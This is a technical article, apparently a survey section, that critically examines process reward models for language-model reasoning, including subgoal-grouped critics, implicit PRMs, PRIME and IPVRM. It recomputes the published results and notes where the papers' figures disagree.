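| How the critic groups actions | Overall accuracy | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
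| By subgoal, from text | 81.3 | 87.8 | 73.9 |
| By subgoal, from text and screenshots | 80.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 |
| All actions in one group | 75.7 | 98.4 | 49.7 |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.7 | 97.2 | 47.2 |

Grouping by subgoal was 7.6 points more accurate than fixed windows. Fixed windows did worse than no division, which suggests that badly placed boundaries can reduce accuracy by hiding relevant evidence. Adding screenshots made little difference. Shang and colleagues think similar-looking screens from different subgoals confuse the critic, but the 0.9-point difference probably amounts to only about three actions.

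Some of the larger difference may come from the cutoff, since the researchers count an action as good if its reward passes 0.4. The single group and the fixed windows accept nearly every good action and about half of the bad ones, so a higher cutoff might suit them better. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them produced a similar pattern and an accuracy of 76.9%, even with the subgoal groups. The result is still good evidence that grouping helps a critic judge actions on a computer, but it is weaker evidence that grouping helps in mathematics, where a boundary usually hides only the text after it.

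On a second benchmark, CUAStepBench, the method found 57.2% of the faulty steps, compared with 30.8% for SeekJudge, a rival method using the same model. But it also raised more false alarms, so its precision was lower, at 30.6% against 44.0%. An agent trained with the method's rewards had an average success rate of 34.5% on three desktop applications, compared with 30.4% for outcome rewards alone.

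### The price of a model's judgement

The most obvious cost of semantic segmentation is running an extra model, but this can be small. Tam and colleagues spent $35. Labelling usually costs far more. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU-hours to make rollout labels for nearly a million steps as a comparison. The overhead is higher when models have to group and score every new attempt during training. The full set of critics used by Shang and colleagues reduced the number of attempts per hour from 92.3 to 60.3 when the agent had to wait for them, but only to 87.9 when they ran in the background.

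A more lasting problem is that the boundaries depend on the instructions. Cohesion favours merging sentences and independence favours separating them, but the two principles don't specify how a segmentation model should balance them. In Janet's solution, the clarinet and piano costs could form one step, because both are weekly costs, or two steps, because each is a separate calculation. Limiting the number or length of steps could settle this, but the boundary would then partly depend on a length rule again. The published prompt that Tam and colleagues gave GPT-4o contains one example and an instruction to keep tables whole, but doesn't otherwise define "step", so changing the prompt could move the boundaries.

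Segmentation is also harder to check than step labels because there is no agreed standard for a correct boundary. Yang and colleagues had people assess several models' verdicts on steps, and found that o1 was right on 96.3% of steps and GPT-4o on 66.8%. A verdict on a piece of algebra can be plainly wrong, but two careful readers may divide Janet's solution differently without either making a mistake. The classifier of Tam and colleagues agreed closely with GPT-4o, but it had learned from GPT-4o's cuts. Agreement between people, or between models that had not learned from each other, would be better evidence of whether reasoning has natural units. Even high agreement wouldn't show that a PRM learns more from those units. ProcessBench takes as given the boundaries that a language model chose when it re-divided the solutions.

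## Doing without boundaries: token rewards from outcome labels

If a reward model scores every token, nobody has to decide where a step ends, but labels are hard to get for so many positions. At eight rollouts per token, a 200-token solution would need 1,600 rollouts, and a human annotator could hardly say whether a single "the" is correct. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid labelling tokens. They train a model, which they call an *implicit PRM*, only on whether each final answer was correct, then compute a score for every token from the trained model's probabilities.

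### A reward made from two models

The method starts with two copies of a language model. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a solution $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

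Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ is a positive constant that scales the reward. The reward is positive if the trained model gives the solution a higher probability than the reference model does. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the reward is a sum of one term per token.

Yuan and colleagues use $\beta = 0.05$. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.4, the token scores $0.05 \times \log 2 \approx 0.035$. If the trained model gives it 0.1 instead, the score is −0.035. Ideally, training makes the mistaken plus sign in Janet's solution less probable, so that this token gets a clearly negative score and the rest of the line does not.

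Any loss that can train an ORM can train this reward. With an outcome label $l$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss (with the minus sign that the paper leaves out) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\, l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l) \log(1 - \sigma(r(y))) \,\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The alternative is a preference loss, which compares a correct solution $y^+$ with a wrong one $y^-$ to the same problem. The best known comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers:

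$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

Both losses depend only on a solution's total reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the individual token scores weakly determined.

### The precedent in preference training

The idea of reading token scores from a log-ratio came from work on DPO. Its original derivation treats a whole answer as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived it again with each token as a separate choice. For a model $\pi^*$ that is optimal for some token reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, they show that

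$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $V^*$ is the expected future reward, including the penalty. The log-ratio is therefore the token's reward plus the change in what the model can expect afterwards, which is the token's advantage. They also prove that every language model is optimal in this sense for some reward. But that reward need not be the one the researchers had in mind, and Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determine how close the two are.

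Rafailov and colleagues support token-level credit with an example. A Reddit user had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They edited a correct summary of the post so that the offer became 250,000 and the job a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO identified the tokens in both errors and gave the other tokens scores similar to those in the correct summary. This is encouraging, but these errors plainly contradict the post, whereas Janet's addition is correct arithmetic and wrong only for the question. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

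Yuan and colleagues extend the idea beyond DPO to any loss that uses the log-ratio as its reward. Cross-entropy, for example, can use a single solution, while DPO needs both a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

### Proposition 3.1, line by line

The theoretical case for the implicit PRM rests on the sum of token scores up to position $t$:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

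(The question $x$ is left out to keep the formulas short.) Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that $q_t$ equals an average of the final reward over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the solution:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Yuan and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the last token. Treating the whole remainder of the solution, $y_{>t}$, as one unit gives a shorter proof:

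$$\begin{aligned}
\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]
&= \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] &(1)\\
&= \beta \log \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}\right] \right) &(2)\\
&= \beta \log \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\; \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})} \right) &(3)\\
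&= \beta \log \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\; \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_\theta(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t}) \right) &(4)\\
&= \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = q_t &(5)
\end{aligned}$$

1. The definition of the reward makes $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ the ratio of the two models' probabilities.
2. The ratio splits into a part for the existing prefix and a part for the completion. The prefix is the same for every completion, so its part moves outside the average.
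3. The average becomes a sum over all completions, each weighted by its probability under the reference model.
4. The reference probabilities cancel.
5. The trained model's probabilities for all possible completions add up to 1.

The exponential in the proposition's average gives extra weight to high rewards. If half of the completions have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 2, the ordinary average is 1. The exponential average is 1.43 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.97 with $\beta = 0.05$, which is almost the maximum.

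### What the identity leaves open

The result is an identity that holds for any two language models, provided that the reference model can produce any output that $\pi_\theta$ can. The proof uses no outcome labels and assumes no training. If the two models are identical, every score is zero and the identity holds trivially. If someone trained $\pi_\theta$ to prefer solutions written in French, $q_t$ would be a correct average of a reward for writing in French.

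The proposition therefore shows that the prefix scores are consistent with the final reward that the model has learned. Whether they track the real chance of success depends on how good that learned reward is. Suppose it were perfect, with the value $a$ for every correct solution and a lower value $b$ for every wrong one. Then

$$e^{q_t/\beta} = p_t\, e^{a/\beta} + (1-p_t)\, e^{b/\beta}$$

where $p_t$ is the prefix value when the reference model does the completing. In this case $q_t$ rises and falls with $p_t$, as a PRM user would want. But the reward would have to be right for every completion that the reference model might write, and Yuan and colleagues train on only eight solutions per problem.

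They also prove that $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum of the reward, which they match with the soft and hard estimates from rollouts. They argue that soft estimates are too low and hard estimates too high, so a value in between could be more accurate. This argument has the same gap, because real rollouts are checked against the known answer, whereas these bounds are computed from the learned reward and will be wrong if the reward model has learned the wrong thing.

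The scores can't be read as probabilities of success either. Before the first token, $q_0$ is zero for every problem, whether easy or hard. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the average score of a token drawn from the reference model is zero or less, and below zero wherever the trained model differs from the reference. A slightly negative token score is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate an error. The useful comparison is between a solution's scores and those of other solutions to the same problem.

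### Boundaries return when scores are combined

Suppose an invented four-token solution has token scores of +0.4, −0.9, +0.3 and −0.2. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the boundaries can go anywhere after training:

| Grouping | Step scores | Lowest step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single tokens | +0.4, −0.9, +0.3, −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Two pairs | −0.5, +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
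| One, two and one | +0.4, −0.6, −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| All in one step | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The total score is the same under every grouping, but the lowest step score depends on how the tokens are grouped. If another solution's lowest step scores −0.55, it ranks below this solution when this solution's tokens form two pairs and above it when they are grouped as one, two and one, even though the solutions and models are unchanged.

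Yuan and colleagues' Best-of-N tests rank each solution by its lowest step reward, so the implicit PRM's published results still depend on step boundaries, even though its labelling and training don't need them. Ranking by total reward would remove that dependence, but the implicit PRM would then act as an ORM.

### The Best-of-N results from 2024

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight sampled solutions each. They tried cross-entropy, DPO and two other preference-learning losses, KTO and NCA. For comparison, they used the same problems and solutions to train a PRM with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Each reward model then picked from 4, 16 or 64 solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500, written by three different generators. The figures for each generator are averages over the three sample sizes, in per cent:

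| Reward model | Mistral 7B solutions | Llama 8B solutions | Llama 70B solutions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 23.5 | 53.7 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 22.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 16.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 | 45.8 |
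| Implicit PRM, KTO | 17.5 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 |

The DPO version beat the retrained Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points and did better with all three generators. The cross-entropy version beat Math-Shepherd by 0.6 points, about three problems out of 500, but did worse on solutions from the largest generator. Two open PRMs trained on other data scored 49.1, between the DPO and cross-entropy versions. DPO and KTO differed by almost five points, so the choice of loss made more difference than the choice between implicit and rollout-based training.

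The control, in the row without reward training, ranks solutions by the log-probabilities that the ordinary chat model gives to their steps, with no reference model. On solutions from the 70-billion-parameter generator, it did better than the cross-entropy version and the retrained Math-Shepherd. So some of the implicit PRM's success comes from the model it was trained from, which had already been through preference training. For DPO, training on outcome labels added 4.6 points.

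Cross-entropy and KTO did worse than majority voting when used to pick a single solution. When Yuan and colleagues instead added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, all four versions beat voting alone, and cross-entropy became the best. Cross-entropy also needed less data, and improved on the generators even when trained on one solution per problem.

A good implicit PRM can be a poor problem solver. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 problems before training, but only 25.8% after training with DPO and 28.6% with cross-entropy. KTO, which produced the weakest reward model, was the only loss that improved accuracy, to 46.6%. Training changes the model's probabilities so that they separate good solutions from bad ones, which is evidently different from making good solutions likely.

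### What outcome labels save

The main attraction is lower compute. Counting both data collection and training, the retrained Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much compute as the cross-entropy implicit PRM. This ratio measures compute, although the paper's abstract describes it as a saving in training data. Both models learned from the same solutions.

Most of the compute saving comes from not running rollouts. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step, which needs 80 extra completions. The size of the saving therefore depends on how many steps the competing method divides each solution into. AdaptiveStep's five labels per solution would need half as many rollouts, and EDU-PRM's trees provide labels without any separate rollouts. The implicit PRM should still take less compute to train than either, but by a factor smaller than 38.8.

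Using it takes more compute, because both the trained model and the reference model must process every solution. Generating and scoring solutions took about 50% longer than with an ordinary PRM when the generator was Mistral 7B, and 10% longer when it was Llama 70B.

Dropping the reference model would avoid this. Yuan and colleagues did so in both training and scoring, and the DPO version still averaged 50.3%. They justify it by treating the reference as a uniform distribution, which adds a constant that cancels when scores are compared. But the constant is added for every token, so it cancels only between steps of equal length. Without a reference model, each token's score is a log-probability and can't be above zero. Merging two steps can then lower the minimum step score but never raise it, which puts long steps at a disadvantage. Dropping the reference model held up in their test, but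 it makes the step boundaries matter more.

### Would step labels help?

If outcome labels leave token scores only weakly determined, adding step labels ought to help. Yuan and colleagues took their DPO model and trained it further on the Math-Shepherd labels. They also tried adding other kinds of problems, removing near-duplicate solutions, and replacing half of the solutions with ones from a base model. The averages printed in their table don't match the nine results in each row:

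| Training data | Printed average | Average of the nine results |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| With general chat instructions | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| With coding problems | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| Half of solutions from a base model | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| With step labels | 49.2 | 50.1 |

Even after the recalculation, none of the additions helped. The difference for step labels is about 0.2 points, too small to count as harm. However, coding problems are now more damaging than general chat instructions, the reverse of the order given in the text.

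This result is weak evidence that step labels are unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues caution that the step labels contain noise from the rollouts and that their training method may not suit these labels. The loss as printed also uses the absolute value of each step's reward, so training on it would push a good step's reward further from zero, whether it was positive or negative, and a bad step's reward towards zero. This may be a misprint, since the text describes raising the rewards of good steps and lowering those of bad ones. Best-of-N is also a poor test of how well a model judges steps.

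### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

Reward hacking is harder to prevent with a fixed reward model, because the language model's solutions drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Updating a rollout-trained PRM would require new rollouts for each batch of solutions. An implicit PRM needs only the outcome labels that answer checking already provides. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this to keep the reward model up to date. Their method, PRIME, begins with three copies of the same fine-tuned model: the policy (the model that learns to solve problems), the implicit PRM and the fixed reference. Each round then works as follows:

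1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A checker marks the answers. For code, the mark is the share of tests passed.
3. A filter removes problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
4. The PRM and the reference model give every token its log-ratio score.
5. The PRM trains on the new solutions and their outcome labels, with cross-entropy.
6. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the checker's marks, with PPO's usual limit on how far one update can go.

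At the start, the PRM is identical to the reference model, so every token scores zero. The PRM learns entirely from the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues found that starting this way worked much better than starting from a PRM pretrained on 500,000 further examples. When they kept the pretrained PRM fixed, its accuracy at telling correct solutions from wrong ones started high but fell during training, while the accuracy of the updated PRMs rose.

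For token $t$ of solution $i$, out of $K$ solutions to the same problem, the advantage is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{s-t} \Big[ r_\phi(y^i_s) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j) \Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the PRM's token score, $\bar r_\phi$ is its average per token, $r_o$ is the checker's mark, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Both parts compare a solution with the others for the same problem, which is called leave-one-out, or RLOO.

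Suppose the invented four-token solution has a wrong answer and one of the other three solutions is correct. The second part of the formula is then 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 for every token. If the other solutions' average token score is zero and there is no discount, the result is:

| Token | Score | Sum of scores from this token on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.13 |
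| 3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 |

Token 1 has the best score but the second-worst advantage, because each token's advantage includes the scores of everything after it.

### How much of the signal is really about tokens?

With no discount, the scores from token $t$ on sum to $r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$, the PRM's score for the whole solution minus its score for the text before that token. The second term doesn't depend on which token the policy chose at $t$, so by a standard result in reinforcement learning, subtracting it can reduce the noise in an update but doesn't change the update's average direction. Leaving aside the group comparison and PPO's limit, PRIME's token scores therefore push the policy, on average, in the same direction as adding a learned outcome score to the checker's mark.

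An experiment by Cui and colleagues fits this reading. They used the implicit PRM in two ways, with these advantages:

$$A_t = r_o(y) - q_{t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

Using the implicit PRM as a value model averaged 36.6% over seven test sets, and using it as a source of rewards averaged 37.8%. The paper concludes that the second use works better. But the two differ only in $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in a solution, so finer credit for individual tokens can't explain the gap.

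Cui and colleagues also describe the token scores as *potential-based reward shaping*, a way of adding intermediate rewards that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same usually requires every finished solution to end at the same potential. In PRIME a solution ends at $r_\phi(y)$, which varies, so errors in the PRM could make the wrong policy score best. Frequent updates reduce this risk, and the advantage always includes the checker's marks.

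### PRIME's results

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after fine-tuning on 230,000 examples. This model averaged 28.8% on five maths and two coding test sets. After 592 rounds with PRIME it reached 43.9%, the source of the paper's headline gain of 15.1 points. But much of that gain would have come from reinforcement learning without token rewards. Cui and colleagues compared the two after 240 rounds, with several reinforcement-learning algorithms:

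| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for RLOO with outcome rewards only, but the seven results in that row average 38.1. Unless one of the seven is a misprint, PRIME's lead with RLOO is 2.9 points rather than 4.1, and outcome rewards alone account for about three-quarters of the improvement over the starting model. PRIME still helped with all four algorithms, which is stronger evidence for it than any single difference in scores.

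PRIME also learned faster, reaching the same training reward as outcome-only RLOO in 40% as many rounds. Each round took 680 seconds compared with 531 for RLOO, so PRIME took about half as long overall. The paper gives the increase in time per round as 24%, but these times imply 28%.

The saving is larger compared with VinePPO, which estimates the value of partial solutions by sampling completions (rollouts) during training. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 96 rounds of training, VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4% on MATH-500, while PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%. PRIME's advantage here is speed, since the accuracies are practically equal.

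Comparisons with other finished models are weaker evidence about token rewards. The final PRIME model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has the same base model, on six of the seven test sets. The abstract claims all seven, but the Qwen model scored higher on MATH-500, 79.8% to 79.2%. PRIME used about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples and no separate data for its reward model. The two models also differ in their training problems and methods, and the largest score gaps are in coding, which the Qwen model was not designed for.

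### Other ways to distribute a reward

PRIME adds up token scores, so a few undeserved high scores can raise the return for all the text before them. *PURE*, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps contribute nothing. This makes it harder for a model to compensate for a bad step by adding steps that score well. It also makes step boundaries matter again, as they do when finished solutions are ranked by their lowest step score.

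Token rewards can also come from a PRM trained on ordinary steps. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) presents P2T, which estimates how much replacing each token in turn with a blank one would change the PRM's score. Computing this directly would take a separate calculation for every token, so P2T approximates all the changes from the PRM's gradients in a single forward and backward pass. In the paper's experiments, P2T reached the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a quarter to a third of the training steps and outperformed existing token-level methods.

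P2T needs no new reward model, but its rewards depend on the PRM it starts from, including any effects of the boundaries used to train that PRM. The paper leaves for future work how best to use the sign of each token's influence, which indicates whether the token raised or lowered the score. In Janet's solution, rewarding the size of the influence without its sign could give a high reward to the correct product in line 2 or to the mistaken plus sign in line 4.

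## Can outcome labels tell which token deserves the credit?

An implicit PRM learns from one label per solution, but methods such as PRIME use its score for every token. Gao and colleagues object that training constrains only the sum of the token scores, while error detection and reinforcement learning rely on the individual scores. Many sets of token scores have the same sum, and a solution's label can't be used to choose between them.

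### Two ways to split one total

Suppose training has brought the total for Janet's solution down to −3, as it should for a wrong answer. Here are two invented ways to divide that total:

| Part of the solution | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Piano cost, 28 * 5 = 140 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ok, now we just need to compute the cost." | 0 | −1 |
| Mistaken addition, 120 + 140 = 260 | −3 | +0.5 |
| "The answer is: 13520." | 0 | −2.5 |
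| Total | −3 | −3 |

The cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 for both splits. Split A locates the mistake, while split B gives the mistaken addition the best score in the solution. The two splits work equally well for ranking finished solutions by total reward, so Best-of-N wouldn't reveal the difference.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary PRM, which outputs an error probability after each step, on outcome labels alone. They used the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution. On wrong solutions, the trained PRM's error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. It had turned into an ORM, because a model can predict the outcome from the finished solution without finding the mistake. The problem therefore isn't specific to log-ratios. Gao and colleagues object only to how implicit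 PRMs train the log-ratio, not to the log-ratio itself.

### When the totals do fix the parts

The two splits fit one solution equally well, but other solutions can distinguish them. In split B, the trained model makes "13520" less probable at the end of the solution. The probabilities of all continuations must add up to 1, so some other continuation after the mistaken addition becomes more probable and gets a higher total. If that continuation also leads to a wrong answer and appears in the training data, training on its label lowers that total.

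Now suppose that every possible continuation after the mistaken addition has a total of −3. By Proposition 3.1, the identity behind the implicit PRM, a prefix's score is an exponential average of the totals of its completions, so the prefix ending in the addition must also score −3. If the text before the addition can still lead to good solutions, its score is higher, so the drop must occur at the addition. In general, the totals of all possible solutions determine every prefix score, and the difference between neighbouring prefix scores gives each token's score.

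So the token scores are undetermined only because the data are finite. In practice, though, training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions, and each label marks a solution as correct or incorrect without specifying its total score. The token scores that the training data don't determine depend on how the network generalises. It may generalise sensibly, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' example of the altered job offer, or it may rely on formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

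### Training every prefix on the outcome

Gao and colleagues propose the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), which keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every position. Each prefix gets a length-normalised score, the average of its token scores so far:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The loss then compares every one of these scores with the outcome label $l$ of the solution:

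$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, l \log \sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big) \Big]$$

The margin $m$, set to 5, pushes the scores of successful and failed solutions further apart. Without the normalisation, scores would tend to grow with prefix length.

This loss gives the correct piano sum in Janet's solution a failing label because the solution later goes wrong. IPVRM's target is the prefix value, the chance of success from this point, and the label is one random observation of that chance, not a judgment that the step is incorrect. Suppose eight sampled solutions share the same opening up to the piano sum, and six of them reach 1,040. The opening then gets six passing labels and two failing ones. With no margin, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\bar v_t) = 0.75$, the same value as a soft estimate from eight rollouts.

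Conversely, when a model makes an error and then corrects it, the flawed prefix gets a passing label. Gao and colleagues accept less accurate labels in exchange for a training signal at every token.

In practice, sampled solutions soon diverge, so most long prefixes appear only once in the data and get a single label. The network has to average over prefixes that are similar rather than identical. The labels within a solution also aren't independent, since all 200 tokens of a failed solution share one outcome. IPVRM therefore gives each prefix a noisy target where it previously had none. This should help, but the estimates still depend on how the network generalises.

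The scores aren't calibrated probabilities either. Gao and colleagues sample five solutions per problem, keep the problems with mixed results, and train on one correct and one wrong solution from each. Every problem therefore has a success rate of one half in the training data, however easy it is. The log-ratio's average under the reference model also can't be above zero, so $\bar v_t$ can't indicate a 90% chance of success across all the solutions to an easy problem. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones.

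To assign credit to a single token, they use the difference between the unnormalised scores of neighbouring prefixes, $t\,\bar v_t - (t-1)\,\bar v_{t-1}$, which is the token's own log-ratio. This value is easy to misread because $\bar v_t$ is a running average, so a token can have a negative score and still raise it. If the average is −2 after 100 tokens and rises to −1.99 with the next, the prospects have improved slightly, but that token's score is −0.99. Comparing candidates for the same position avoids this problem, because the earlier prefix adds the same amount to each difference.

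### How well IPVRM locates errors

Gao and colleagues tested IPVRM against implicit PRMs trained with cross-entropy and with DPO, on four base models. Best-of-N accuracy is an average over 4, 16 and 64 candidates on MATH-500 and Minerva Math:

| Base model | ProcessBench F1: cross-entropy | DPO | IPVRM | Best-of-N: cross-entropy | DPO | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
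| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The results fit their argument. Outside the smallest model, the three methods pick answers almost equally well, so they must have learned similarly useful totals, but IPVRM is better at locating errors in all four cases. Its lead shrinks from more than 11 points on the smallest model to about 3 on the largest. This may mean that larger networks divide the total among tokens more sensibly without help, though four models from two families are too few to be sure.

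Another baseline, EndoRM, takes token scores from the fine-tuned model without any reward training. It scored about 30 on ProcessBench at every model size. On the two smallest models, it beat both implicit PRMs, so outcome training apparently left their token scores less useful than those of a model trained without outcome labels. On Qwen3-8B, both implicit PRMs beat EndoRM by more than 11 points.

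Under-determination may not explain the whole difference. All the reward models were trained on solutions with explicit tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions lack, so part of the implicit PRMs' weakness may come from sensitivity to format. IPVRM also used a $\beta$ of 10, while the other methods used 0.05. The margin matters less, since IPVRM on Qwen3-0.6B still reached 37.0 on ProcessBench without it, although its Best-of-N accuracy fell to 26.1, slightly below DPO.

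The results in the table come from scoring each step by its own tokens alone. Yuan and colleagues' original procedure scores the whole prefix up to the end of the step. With Qwen3-0.6B, the choice makes a clear difference:

| Method | Whole prefix | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

A running total probably reacts too slowly. If 150 good tokens score +1 each and the 40 tokens of a mistaken step score −2 each, the total is still +70, so the prefix looks sound even though the step alone scores −80. IPVRM leads under both procedures. Still, Gao and colleagues present it as a method that trains the quantity it later uses, and it works best with a quantity it trains only indirectly. Scoring single steps also makes the result depend again on where the step boundaries fall.

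The evidence for assigning credit to single tokens from outcome labels is discouraging. Gao and colleagues cut one solution to each MATH-500 problem at a random point, tried the five most probable next tokens and let the model finish the solution from each. Across these 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's score difference and the final result was 0.02, within sampling error of zero. The score of the whole prefix predicted the result better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

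This test is harsher than it needs to be. Each branch had only one completion, and most tokens barely change the result, so even perfect token scores would correlate only weakly with it. A more informative test would run many completions from each candidate and compare candidates only with others at the same position. Still, the paper provides no direct evidence that IPVRM can identify which individual token deserves the credit, and it describes IPVRM's differences as a local training signal rather than an estimate of a token's long-term effect.

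### Correct steps and promising steps

More outcome labels would reduce the ambiguity in token scores, but they wouldn't turn a score for likely success into a score for correctness. Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction for rollout labels. The two can differ in either direction:

| | Raises the chance of a correct answer | Lowers the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct step** | Working out that piano costs $140 | Starting a valid method that the model can't carry through |
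| **Flawed step** | Guessing a formula that happens to hold | Adding the two costs when the question asks for the difference |

Outcome labels cannot reveal an error that never affects the answer, no matter how many solutions a researcher samples. ProcessBench found that such errors are common in solutions to hard problems.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes a reward model trained to predict the final reward from every prefix. In one example, a language model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, then continued correctly with 13, 21 and 34. The reward model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the later numbers. The recovery is reasonable for a forecast of the final reward, but the list still contains the mistake, so a score for correctness should not recover.

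ProcessBench tests IPVRM on correctness, which is not its training target. This may also help explain why scoring the current step worked better. A change in the chance of success matches "this step is wrong" more closely than the chance itself, which also depends on the problem's difficulty and everything written earlier.

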